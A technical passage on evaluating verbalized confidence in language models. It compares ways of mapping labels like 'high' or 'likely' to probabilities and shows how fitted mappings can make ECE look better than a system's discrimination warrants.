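
Rare labels need a better estimate as well as a better interval. If an evaluator maps a label to 100% because all three of its answers were right, one later mistake with that label makes the log score infinite. The usual remedy is to add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong one, so a label with $c$ correct answers in $n$ uses gets $(c+1)/(n+2)$, and three out of three becomes 80%. This is the label's expected accuracy given the answers, if every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand.

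Shrinkage replaces the imaginary coin flips with what people take the label to mean. If $r$ is the readers' value, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{c+mr}{n+m},$$

where $m$ is the number of graded answers that the readers' value counts for. Ordinary smoothing is the case $r=0.5$ and $m=2$. The readers' value dominates when a label is rare, and its influence fades as answers accumulate.

Suppose readers take F's labels to mean 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With $m=10$, high gets 0.66 and medium gets 0.68. With $m=20$, high gets 0.70 and medium gets 0.67. The labels switch to the right order once $m$ passes 13, although F's answers are the same. An evaluator who uses shrinkage should report $m$, and preferably choose it by testing several values on held-out data.

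*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used a cruder combination. It mapped each expression to its average accuracy on a held-out set of $N$ questions, but used a survey of 123 people for expressions that made up less than $1/N$ of the answers. Because $1/N$ of the answers is a single answer, an expression used once would be mapped to 0% or 100%.

This fitted mapping had a lower ECE than the survey values in 13 of 15 comparisons, which covered five models on three sets of questions. For GPT-4 on science questions, using the fitted numbers reduced ECE from 0.148 to 0.028. But discrimination, measured by tracking accuracy as users discard the least confident answers, also got worse in 13 of the 15. A likely reason is that the fitted numbers put some expressions in a new order that didn't hold up on other questions.

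### Forcing the labels into order

Isotonic regression prevents such reordering. It finds the mapping with the lowest Brier score on the graded answers among all mappings that give higher labels probabilities at least as high. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which dates from 1955, does this in a few steps:

1. Give each label its observed accuracy and start from the lowest label.
2. If the next label up has a lower accuracy than the one below it, merge the two and give both their pooled accuracy.
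3. Compare the merged group with the label below it, and merge again if they are out of order.
4. Continue upwards until every label is in order.

System F's accuracy rises from 0.30 at low confidence to 0.70 at medium, then falls to 0.60 at high. The algorithm therefore pools the medium and high answers, 52 correct out of 80, and gives both labels 0.65. That is still above 0.30, so it stops. If F had been right on 14 of its 20 low-confidence answers, low would have matched medium at 0.70 but exceeded the merged value of 0.65, and the algorithm would have merged all three labels at 0.66.

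F's Brier score is 0.222 with the observed accuracies and 0.224 after the merger. Its AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.61 because the merger turns pairs that were mostly in the wrong order into ties.

The merger shows that the graded answers don't support treating F's high-confidence answers as more reliable than its medium ones. Mapping high to 0.60 and medium to 0.70 would hide this problem by giving F credit for a distinction it drew backwards. The effect is much larger for System A with its high and low labels swapped. If each label is mapped to its observed accuracy, A keeps its Brier score of 0.1545. Isotonic regression instead merges all three labels at 0.68, which gives a score of 0.218, the same as the constant forecast's.

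Merged values appear on a calibration curve as a flat stretch, which *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) treats as a sign of unreliable forecasts, but the sign is weak with only 40 answers per label. If F's high answers were right 70% of the time and its medium ones 60%, samples of this size would still show them in the wrong order about one time in seven. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that isotonic estimates converge on the true accuracies as data accumulate, so a larger test would eventually separate the two labels. This holds only if the true accuracies are in order. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that the method otherwise gives a suboptimal mapping.

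Refitting can greatly change a published result. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models rated their confidence in classes, and scoring each class at its midpoint gave an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27. Isotonic regression reduced this to between 0.005 and 0.032. The paper concludes that the midpoints were at fault, not the ratings. The low ECE alone can't establish that, because *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the data it is fitted to, even if the ratings are useless. The ratings still helped predict when the models would decline to answer, which is better evidence that they carried information.

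### Keeping every level

Merging costs more when a system uses many levels of confidence. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve with only two parameters. Given a stated confidence $q$, it computes

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s\,\ell+t)}},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

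If the slope $s$ is positive, the curve always rises, so it never merges or reorders levels and cannot change AUROC. An evaluator can also use the curve on labels, but must first give each label a starting number.

Shen tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and TruthfulQA. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100, and Shen fitted the mappings on 200 questions per dataset. The two methods had similar ECEs, but isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one.

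After fitting, a model can have a low ECE even if its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling cut the smallest Gemma 3 model's ECE on the science questions from 0.687 to 0.030, but its AUROC was only 0.516, where 0.5 is chance. Temperature scaling, which has no shift $t$, only cut the ECE to 0.262. It can't move a confidence from above 50% to below 50%, and this model was right on about a quarter of the questions.

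Shen also asked when a company could safely accept a model's confident answers without a human check. For each confidence threshold, the procedure calculates an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers. It uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is wider than Wilson's but guarantees its stated coverage, and corrects for trying several thresholds. Three of the 22 model-dataset combinations qualified at a 20% error limit, and none at 10%. The stricter limit is hard to meet with a small sample. Even without the correction, a model whose 200 answers were all accepted would have to make no more than 12 mistakes (6%) to show with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below 10%.

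### Labels as cuts on a hidden scale

An ordinal threshold model starts from an account of how the labels arise. It assumes that each answer has a hidden level of confidence $x$, and that the system says "low" below a first cutoff $t_1$, "high" above a second cutoff $t_2$, and "medium" in between. In the simplest version, $x$ follows the two equal-width bell curves of signal detection theory, here one for wrong answers and one for correct ones, with their centres a distance $d$ apart. If wrong answers are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the probability for "high" is

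$$p_{\text{high}}=\frac{\bar a\,[1-\Phi(t_2-d)]}{\bar a\,[1-\Phi(t_2-d)]+(1-\bar a)\,[1-\Phi(t_2)]},$$

where $\bar a$ is the base rate and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the standard bell curve below $x$.

This simple model fits System A well. With $d=1.4$ and cutoffs at −0.06 and 1.0, it gives accuracies of 90%, 61% and 24% for high, medium and low, against observed accuracies of 90%, 60% and 25%. The counts at each cutoff also give a separate estimate of $d$, and for A the two estimates are 1.37 and 1.43. The model fits System F poorly. Its estimates of $d$ are 0.83 at the cutoff between low and medium and 0.09 at the cutoff between medium and high, so the second cutoff barely separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The two estimates differ by about two and a half standard errors.

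If the curves could have different widths, F would fit perfectly, but only because the model would then have four parameters for the four proportions in a three-label table. It would fit any such table with no empty cells, so the fit would not be evidence for the model. With different widths, accuracy also need not keep rising with confidence. If wrong answers are more spread out than correct ones, the highest levels of confidence can belong mostly to wrong answers.

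In the study of four open models on factual questions, Cacioli found that the widths differed. The ratio of the spread for wrong answers to the spread for correct ones ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 1.18 for the Llama base model. Accuracy still rose with confidence across quarters of the data in every case. The bell-curve model predicts a straight line when the shares of correct and wrong answers above each cutoff are converted to positions on a standard bell curve and plotted against each other. The results fit that line almost exactly, but this is a fairly lenient test because both shares must rise as the cutoff falls. The study also measured confidence by token probability, which varies continuously, rather than by a choice of words.

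A more basic assumption is that a single scale lies behind the labels. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a broad class of decision models in which one hidden variable is enough to determine both the choice and the confidence in it. It also cautions that a signal that rises and falls with the evidence could come from a simpler heuristic. The assumption would fail for a system that says "perhaps" sometimes out of doubt and sometimes out of politeness, or for one that is more cautious about medicine than about film trivia.

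### Scoring answers the mapping has not seen

A fitted mapping looks better than it is on the answers used to fit it, so evaluators score it on other answers. The simplest way is to split the data once, but then the answers used for fitting don't count towards the score. With cross-validation, they all count. The evaluator divides the answers into, say, ten groups, fits the mapping on nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until every group has been used for scoring. Answers to questions about the same passage should stay in one group, because their results are related.

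In the extreme version, each group is a single answer. System F's Brier score is then 0.236 with separate numbers for high and medium, and 0.233 with isotonic regression, which merges the two. The merged mapping was slightly worse on the fitted data but is slightly better here, because it doesn't fit a difference that may be noise.

In sequential scoring, the evaluator predicts whether each answer is right using only the earlier answers. Suppose a system's first five high-confidence answers are right, right, wrong, right and right, and the evaluator uses $(c+1)/(n+2)$ as the probability that each one is right.

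| Answer | Earlier correct / total | Prediction | Grade | Log penalty | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.50 | Right | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1 / 1 | 0.67 | Right | 0.405 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 2 / 2 | 0.75 | Wrong | 1.386 | 0.563 |
| 4 | 2 / 3 | 0.60 | Right | 0.511 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 3 / 4 | 0.67 | Right | 0.405 | 0.111 |

The log penalties add up to 3.40. If the evaluator had known from the start that four of the five answers would be right and predicted 0.80 each time, the total would have been 2.50. The difference of 0.90 is the extra penalty from having to learn the label's value. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, recommend smoothed predictions for this purpose, since raw observed accuracy would have made the third prediction 100%.

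With this smoothing, the order of a label's right and wrong answers affects its total squared error but not its total log penalty. An evaluator who uses the Brier score should therefore shuffle the questions and average over several orders.

According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the total penalty for learning the mapping grows roughly as $\tfrac{k}{2}\ln n$ for $k$ fitted numbers and $n$ answers. The penalty per answer therefore shrinks as the test gets longer, from 0.048 for System F's 100 answers to 0.009 for System A's 1,000.

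On a small test, fitting the labels' numbers in hindsight can change how good the labels look. With numbers fitted this way, F's log score is 0.636, against 0.680 for a constant forecast at its base rate. When the evaluator has to learn both the numbers and the base rate sequentially, the scores are 0.683 and 0.701. F's labels still beat the constant forecast, but by less than half as much.

### Learning the numbers without grades

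*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fits a mapping without checking whether the system's answers are correct. The framework is for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. A language model lists the relevant factors, such as stable employment and a good credit history, then judges up to 256 combinations of them on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

The researchers want a formula that predicts the probability of approval from the factors. Fitting it requires numbers for the labels, but estimating those numbers requires the formula, so they use expectation-maximization to alternate between the two. Suppose the formula predicts a probability of 0.60 for one combination of factors, and the model called it "likely", which currently stands for 0.75. The method takes the midpoint on the log-odds scale, about 0.68, as its estimate for that case. It then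 refits the formula to these estimates, sets each label's number to the average estimate for the cases with that label, and repeats.

The fitted numbers make the model's labels consistent with one another, but not necessarily accurate. Consistency alone also can't determine the numbers, because the labels and the formula would agree perfectly if all seven labels stood for 50% and the formula always gave 50%. He and colleagues rule out this solution with starting values from psychology, limits on each label's range and a penalty for predictions on the wrong side of 50%, so their choices partly determine the result.

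They also tested whether models keep the labels in order. In each pair of combinations, one had every favourable factor of the other and at least one more, and a model passed if it gave that combination a label at least as high as the other's. Three Qwen models passed on 87.6% of 7,680 pairs, with results from 80.8% to 94.2% depending on the model and dataset. Because ties counted as passes, a model that always gave the label "neutral" would have scored 100%, and one that picked labels at random would have scored about 57%.

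Learning the numbers seemed to help with decisions. With the largest Qwen model, average accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 71.8% when the researchers used fixed numbers from earlier work. About half of the gain came from one dataset, on stock prices. He et al. call the resulting probabilities calibrated, but they tested whether the probabilities ranked cases as human judges did, not whether events given a 70% probability happened 70% of the time.

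### Rewriting the answer to match the fit

A fitted mapping doesn't help people who see only the original words. In retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration, Yeh and colleagues use the mapping to change those words. They first use their three language-model readers to estimate how confident an answer sounds. They correct that estimate with Platt scaling, fitted on 30% of each dataset, and look up hedging phrases that convey the corrected confidence. Another language model then rewrites the answer using those phrases.

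On the other 70% of the data, this reduced ECE by an average of 38% to 43%, depending on the dataset. The same three models helped build the list of phrases and judged the rewritten answers, so the improvement for human readers may be smaller. Starting from the agreement among 20 sampled answers instead of the original wording reduced ECE by 45% to 59%. The difference between the two methods was clearer in discrimination.

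| Average AUROC of the wording | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.513 | 0.498 | 0.610 |
| Rewritten, using the original wording | 0.533 | 0.488 | 0.600 |
| Rewritten, using agreement among samples | 0.636 | 0.588 | 0.664 |

Correcting the confidence expressed in the original wording made the answers better calibrated but barely improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Improving that separation required new information from the repeated samples.

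Yeh and colleagues chose Platt scaling after comparing it with alternatives. Isotonic regression had almost the same ECE but was unstable on small calibration sets, possibly because it can map a small group of answers to exactly 0% if all were wrong or 100% if all were right.

### What each method needs

An evaluator needs about 250 graded answers with a given label to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points, if that accuracy is around 80%. If the system uses the label on one answer in twenty, the test needs about 5,000 questions. The other methods need less data because they rely on stronger assumptions.

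| Method | Data | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | Hundreds of graded answers per label | None about how the labels relate to one another |
| Smoothing and shrinkage | Any number of graded answers, plus a reader survey for shrinkage | The starting value is a reasonable guess and has a sensible weight |
| Isotonic regression | Enough graded answers to put neighbouring labels in order | Higher labels are never less accurate |
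| Platt scaling | Enough graded answers to fit two parameters (Shen used 200) | The labels have sensible starting numbers, and a smooth curve can correct them |
| Threshold model | Right and wrong answers under every label, and at least four labels to test a version with unequal widths | One hidden scale, stable cutoffs and bell-shaped curves |
| IDEA | No grades, but up to 256 labelled cases per decision | The model uses its labels consistently, and the starting values and limits are sound |

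The methods that use grades also assume that answers with a given label will be right as often on new questions as on the graded ones. This may not be true if the task changes.

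## How a fitted mapping flatters a system

A fitted mapping is more reliable for translating a system's labels than for measuring the system, because an evaluator can use graded answers to raise the score in ways unrelated to how well the system chose its labels. Testing the mapping on new answers reveals only some of these increases.

### Learning noise

Suppose a system answers 60 questions and assigns ten labels to the answers at random, using each label six times. Each answer has a 70% chance of being right, whatever its label. The labels are therefore worthless, and the best forecast is 0.70 for every answer, which has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

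An evaluator who maps each label to its observed accuracy will appear to do better. If a label has $n$ answers and a true accuracy of $\theta$, its observed accuracy $a$ averages $\theta$ and has variance $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. On the answers used for the fit, the label's Brier score is $a(1-a)$, with an expected value of

$$E[a(1-a)]=\theta-\left(\theta^2+\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\right)=\theta(1-\theta)\left(1-\frac1n\right).$$

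With six answers per label this is 0.21 × 5/6 = 0.175. On new answers the error in $a$ counts against the mapping, and the expected score is

$$\theta(1-\theta)+E[(a-\theta)^2]=\theta(1-\theta)\left(1+\frac1n\right),$$

which is 0.245. So the worthless labels look 0.035 better than the constant forecast on the old answers and turn out 0.035 worse on new ones.

With $K$ worthless labels and $N$ answers, both shifts are $\theta(1-\theta)K/N$. This holds even if some labels are more common than others, provided that each occurs at least once and the new answers have the same mix of labels. Ten labels on 60 answers shift the score by 17% of the constant forecast's score, and three labels on 1,000 answers shift it by 0.3%.

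Held-out data expose this problem, but ECE on held-out data is also biased. It averages absolute gaps, so chance differences between a label's number and its accuracy count as miscalibration. Even if its number is exactly right, a label with $n$ test answers has an expected gap of about $\sqrt{2\theta(1-\theta)/(\pi n)}$. With exactly the right numbers for its three labels, System B would still have an average ECE of about 0.018 on 1,000 new answers and 0.06 on 100. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the bias grows as a model approaches perfect calibration, so it distorts ECE more after fitting than before. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) found that common estimators can greatly overstate or understate the gain from recalibration, especially with small test sets.

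### Overconfidence that disappears

System B's "high" answers were right 70% of the time, so "high" is badly overconfident if it is read as 0.90 and perfectly calibrated if it is read as 0.70. Scoring on held-out data doesn't change this. If B's observed accuracies are also its true ones, numbers fitted on the first 1,000 answers would score about 0.2165 on the next 1,000, compared with 0.251 for the readers' values. The new answers would confirm that B's "high" means 70% accuracy, but they wouldn't show whether "high" was a reasonable word for it.

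Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) ran into this problem in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. Five Qwen2.5 models chose among labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers first set each label's value to the observed accuracy of the answers given that label. They judged this circular and switched to fixed numbers.

Tian and colleagues' 2023 comparison of survey values with fitted numbers shows how much the choice between them can matter. The five models they tested, all now superseded, picked phrases from a list ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". The researchers used five-fold cross-validation to fit the numbers, so the fitted scores come from held-out questions.

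The table's measure of discrimination is selective accuracy, which is based on discarding the least confident answers. Higher is better, but unlike AUROC, it also rises with the model's overall accuracy.

| Model and questions | ECE, survey | ECE, fitted | Selective accuracy, survey | Selective accuracy, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.166 | 0.064 | 0.703 | 0.674 |
| Claude 2, TruthfulQA | 0.381 | 0.099 | 0.530 | 0.446 |
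| Llama 2 70B, TruthfulQA | 0.376 | 0.047 | 0.407 | 0.435 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.931 | 0.927 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.867 | 0.863 |

On SciQ, fitting cut GPT-3.5's ECE by more than half, but its answers and phrases were the same under both mappings. A reader who understood the phrases as the survey respondents did would have been just as misled. Selective accuracy fell slightly, so the fitted numbers were a little worse for deciding which answers to discard.

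Fitting didn't lower ECE for GPT-4 or Claude 1 on TriviaQA. The survey's numbers were only about five points off on average, so there was little to correct, and the fitted numbers had their own sampling error. An increase from 0.051 to 0.056 could easily be chance.

Tian and colleagues also reported scores after temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a mapping's numbers with a single fitted parameter. Scaling the survey's numbers reduced GPT-4's ECE on SciQ from 0.148 to 0.024. Fitting every phrase separately and then scaling gave 0.052. After scaling, the survey's numbers and the fitted ones had almost equal Brier scores, at 0.170 and 0.172 for GPT-4 and 0.223 and 0.220 for GPT-3.5. Most of the benefit of the phrase-by-phrase fit on these questions therefore came from a general correction for overconfidence. The fit helped more on TruthfulQA, where GPT-3.5's Brier score fell from 0.333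 to 0.270.

An evaluator can get a very low ECE without using the system's confidence. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, took a popular image classifier and replaced every confidence with a single number, the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 separate images. On 40,000 test images this reduced ECE from 0.094 to 0.002, while temperature scaling only reached 0.026. Accuracy stayed at 85%, because the classifier's choices did not change. The constant would therefore rank first in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE, and Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that relied mainly or entirely on those two measures. The Brier score, however, worsened from 0.227 to 0.275.

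Some studies of language models have accidentally produced nearly constant confidence scores. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), Platt scaling compressed one model's confidence into the range from 0.56 to 0.61. ECE was 0.021, but AUROC was 0.481, slightly worse than chance. The results were similar for GPT-4o's ten confidence classes in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, where the isotonic fit cut ECE from 0.266 to 0.001 but AUROC was only 0.546.

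### Better calibration without a fit

ECE can improve while discrimination gets worse even without a fitted mapping. Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical exam questions. Most were questions on which four copies of the model, each prompted as a different kind of specialist, had disagreed.

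One part of the method checks an answer for consistency. The model first gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then turns the explanation into four factual questions and answers them twice, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The final confidence is the original one multiplied by the share of questions on which the two answers match. If the original confidence is 0.9 and the answers match on two of the four questions, the final confidence is 0.45.

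On 250 questions from MedQA, based on US licensing exams, this check halved a single specialist's ECE from 0.355 to 0.178, but AUROC fell from 0.574 to 0.556. Accuracy stayed at 54.4% while average confidence dropped from 0.90 to 0.42, so the check replaced severe overconfidence with milder underconfidence. Martinez explains that the check compresses all the scores but uses consistency as an imperfect stand-in for correctness, so a model that is consistently wrong keeps its high confidence.

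AUROC also fell on two of the other three question sets but rose from 0.537 to 0.678 on the third. The confidence intervals before and after the check overlap on all four sets, so the study doesn't establish that the check harms discrimination, but it does show that ECE can halve without any gain in discrimination. The full system, which weights the four specialists' votes by consistency, improved both measures on the 250 MedQA questions, to an ECE of 0.091 and an AUROC of 0.630.

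### Labels that run backwards

A fitted mapping can also hide that a system uses its labels the wrong way round. System A kept its fitted score of 0.1545 when its high and low labels were swapped, because resolution does not depend on which label is meant to be higher.

Isotonic regression doesn't allow the reversal, but it can still produce a very low ECE for such a system by giving every label nearly the same number. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) gives an example. An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's internal activations and describe them in words. In the paper's test, the other model had learned to hide one of 20 secret words, and the oracle had to name it.

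They tried five ways of measuring confidence on four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each combination. In the simplest, the oracle wrote a number from 0 to 100. In the most successful, the oracle scored each of the 20 candidate words, and they used the winning word's share of the probability as its confidence. They then fitted several mappings on a random half of the samples and tested them on the other half.

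| Oracle and confidence method | AUROC | ECE before fitting | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, written number | 0.404 | 0.744 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, candidate words | 0.936 | 0.090 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-9B, written number | 0.500 | 0.789 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B, candidate words | 0.922 | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

The Qwen oracle wrote higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right. The Gemma oracle wrote "100" almost every time. After fitting, both had a lower ECE than the method that separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Because the Gemma oracle is right 22% of the time, a mapping can make its confidence well calibrated just by replacing "100" with 22%.

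Torrielli and colleagues say that the fitted mappings learn from the grades and can't change the order of the scores, so AUROC is what distinguishes the methods once grades exist. Platt scaling can be an exception, because a negative fitted slope reverses the order, which would turn the Qwen oracle's highest numbers into its lowest. An evaluator should therefore report the sign of the slope, as Shen did. It was positive in all 22 combinations of model and dataset.

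The Brier score would also have distinguished the methods. A constant forecast of 23.4%, the Qwen oracle's accuracy, scores 0.179. The candidate-word method scored 0.100 before any fitting, partly because it found the right word more often.

No mapping can recover information that a label leaves out. When the researchers offered the Qwen oracle five labels from "very low" to "very high", "very high" was the most likely choice on nearly every sample, so the chosen label carried almost no information. The exact probability the oracle gave to "very high" was informative, with an AUROC of 0.778, but someone who sees only the label can't use it.

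### Credit for knowing which questions are hard

Some evaluators fit a separate mapping for each subject or question set. Consider a system that calls every answer "likely" and is right on 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its labels never vary, so they don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With one mapping, "likely" means 0.65 and the Brier score is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. With two mappings, "likely" means 0.90 on easy questions and 0.40 on hard ones, and the score falls to the average of 0.09 and 0.24, or 0.165.

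The whole gain of 0.0625 is resolution, almost as much as the 0.0631 that System A got from three informative labels. But this resolution comes from the evaluator's knowledge of which questions were easy. AUROC also rises, from 0.50 to 0.77, if the evaluator computes it from the fitted numbers over all the questions together, because the two numbers rank answers to easy questions above answers to hard ones.

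The law of total variance separates the two contributions. Let $a_{dk}$ be the accuracy of label $k$ in domain $d$, $a_d$ the overall accuracy in that domain, and $w_{dk}$ and $w_d$ the corresponding shares of the answers. Then

$$\sum_{d,k}w_{dk}(a_{dk}-\bar a)^2=\underbrace{\sum_d w_d(a_d-\bar a)^2}_{\text{knowing the domain}}+\underbrace{\sum_{d,k}w_{dk}(a_{dk}-a_d)^2}_{\text{the labels, within domains}}.$$

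In the example, the first term is 0.0625 and the second is zero. An evaluator who uses separate mappings should credit the system only with the second term. This is equivalent to comparing the system with a constant forecast for each domain rather than a single constant forecast for the whole test.

Ghosh and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They compared their models' stated confidence with the output of a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal state how consistently it will answer a question. Across all the test questions, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.086, but it rose to 0.83 after the researchers calibrated each measure separately for each combination of model and question set. They attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty. Calibration moves an uninformative measure towards the accuracy of its group, so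 two uninformative measures end up close to the same numbers and appear to agree.

Knowing the proportion of correct cases in advance is a simpler form of the same advantage. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) presents a method that uses a language model's probabilities to estimate whether statements are true. The method's ECE was 0.1 when true and false statements were equally common and 0.4 in the test with the most uneven split. When the researchers supplied the correct proportions of true and false statements, ECE fell to as low as 0.04, while AUROC did not change.

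The way an evaluator splits the data can let such knowledge in unnoticed. In the activation-oracle study, both random halves contained the same 20 secret words. For the confidence numbers that a smaller Qwen oracle wrote, Platt scaling gave an ECE of 0.009 on that split, but 0.219 when fitted on ten of the words and tested on the other ten. The oracle's numbers hardly varied, so the ECE of 0.219 mostly reflects how much harder one group of words was than the other.

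Separate mappings are reasonable if the people who use the system will have them too. A company that knows whether a question concerns contracts or arithmetic can show its staff a different percentage for each. The score then measures the system and the company's records together.

### Choosing after seeing the results

An evaluator also has to decide which kind of mapping to fit, how many labels to keep and which to merge. Choosing the options that give the best score also fits noise.

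In the example of ten worthless labels on 60 answers, an evaluator worried about overfitting might merge the labels into two tiers after looking at the grades, putting the five most accurate labels in the top tier and the other five in the bottom one. Every answer had the same 70% chance of being right, but each label's observed accuracy has a standard deviation of about 19 points, so on average the top tier will be right about 84% of the time and the bottom tier about 56%. The expected resolution is about 0.02, compared with 0.0035 if the evaluator had formed the tiers before seeing the grades. The two-number mapping is less cautious than it looks, because the evaluator used the grades on all ten labels to make it.

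Testing on held-out data helps if the evaluator makes every choice before looking at that data. An evaluator who tries twenty mappings on the held-out answers and reports the best one has used those answers for fitting too.

The choice of measure gives similar freedom. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence had a clearly lower ECE than the probe with 15 bins (0.037 against 0.050), but almost the same ECE with 10 bins (0.033 against 0.034). The probe had the better Brier score, at 0.152 against 0.171. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) ranked eight recalibration techniques on a set of small images under 32 versions of the calibration error, and found that the order changed dramatically from one version to another. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* adds that the choice of estimator affects which recalibration method looks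 best, and suggests that this may have influenced the conclusions of earlier studies.

### What regular users learn

There is a good argument for fitted mappings. If System B's regular users have learned to treat "high" as 70%, a fitted mapping describes how useful the labels are to them, and the readers' values understate that usefulness.

The argument applies to overconfident labels, and even to reversed ones, since a user can learn that "low" marks the good answers. It doesn't apply to noise, because users can't benefit from a pattern that won't recur. It also doesn't justify crediting the system for differences between domains that users could see for themselves.

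It also requires users to learn nearly all of the correction. Suppose that they have moved a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the readers' values to the labels' true accuracies. The remaining gap for each label is $1-\lambda$ times the original, so the miscalibration penalty shrinks by the square of that. For System B,

$$\text{Brier}=0.2158+(1-\lambda)^2\times0.0349.$$

Users who have moved halfway to the fitted mapping avoid three quarters of the penalty, but their score of 0.2245 is still worse than the constant forecast's 0.2176. They have to move about 77% of the way before B's labels are better than no labels.

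How long this takes depends on how firmly people hold their first impression. If that impression counts as much as ten graded answers, they need about 34 graded answers with a label to get 77% of the way. That is not many for someone who learns the outcome every time, such as a programmer who runs the system's code.

Many users don't find out whether the answers they get are right. Someone who reads "high" as 90% may see no reason to check those answers, and then hears only about the mistakes that cause trouble. If every mistake comes to light but only one correct answer in ten gets confirmed, B's "high" answers will seem to be right only 19% of the time, and the user won't learn the fitted mapping from experience.

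Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed, and that the effect could last after the AI was no longer involved. Telling people immediately whether each decision was right weakened the effect. The study did not measure how people read the AI's labels, but it suggests that without feedback they tend to adopt an AI's confidence instead of correcting it.

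*Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people can learn to correct an AI's confidence, including a condition in which the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. Participants found out after each judgment whether they had been right. An ideal observer could use the confidence scores to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones 97% of the time. With System A's labels, the best rule is to trust the high and medium answers and reject the low ones, which is right 78% of the time. With System B's, it is to trust every answer, which is right 68% of the time. Learning would therefore be much easier under the experiment's conditions than from labels like these.

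The argument also assumes that the system keeps using its labels the same way, but a model update can suddenly invalidate what users have learned. And it assumes that one mapping suits all users. In the example of the system that always says "likely", people who ask easy questions would learn that the word means 90%, and people who ask hard ones would learn that it means 40%. A single fitted value of 65% is 25 points off for both groups.

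Newcomers don't share the regular users' mapping either. If a fraction $q$ of B's answers go to newcomers, who hold the readers' values, and the rest go to regular users, who have learned the fitted values, the average score is $0.2158+0.0349q$. This is worse than the constant forecast's score once newcomers receive more than about 5% of the answers.

So the defence works best for a stable group of users who see the outcome of most answers, or for software that applies the mapping automatically. It is weak for a public chatbot, where many users are new and most never find out which answers were wrong.

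### Reporting both scores

An evaluator can serve both audiences by reporting two Brier scores, one using the readers' values and one using a fitted mapping that keeps the labels in order. The table gives both scores for four of the example systems, each of which answered 680 of 1,000 questions correctly. The readers' values for high, medium and low are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A constant forecast of 0.68 scores 0.2176.

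| | Readers' values | Fitted, order kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1550 | 0.1545 | 0.0005 |
| System B | 0.2507 | 0.2158 | 0.0349 |
| System E | 0.1610 | 0.1349 | 0.0261 |
| System A, high and low swapped | 0.4190 | 0.2176 | 0.2014 |

Translating System A's labels would help very little. System B's labels do harm when people take them at face value and barely help once translated, so its developer can't fix them by choosing better words. System B needs a better way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

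System E is worse than A for newcomers but much better for people who know its record. Its medium-confidence answers are right 82% of the time, while readers expect 60%. A stronger word for that tier would give newcomers most of the benefit of knowing the record. Either score alone would rank A and E without showing that the order depends on who reads the labels.

The swapped version of A looks useless in the fitted column, where it scores 0.2176. Its score falls to 0.1545 under a mapping with no constraint on order, a sign that the labels contain information but run the wrong way.

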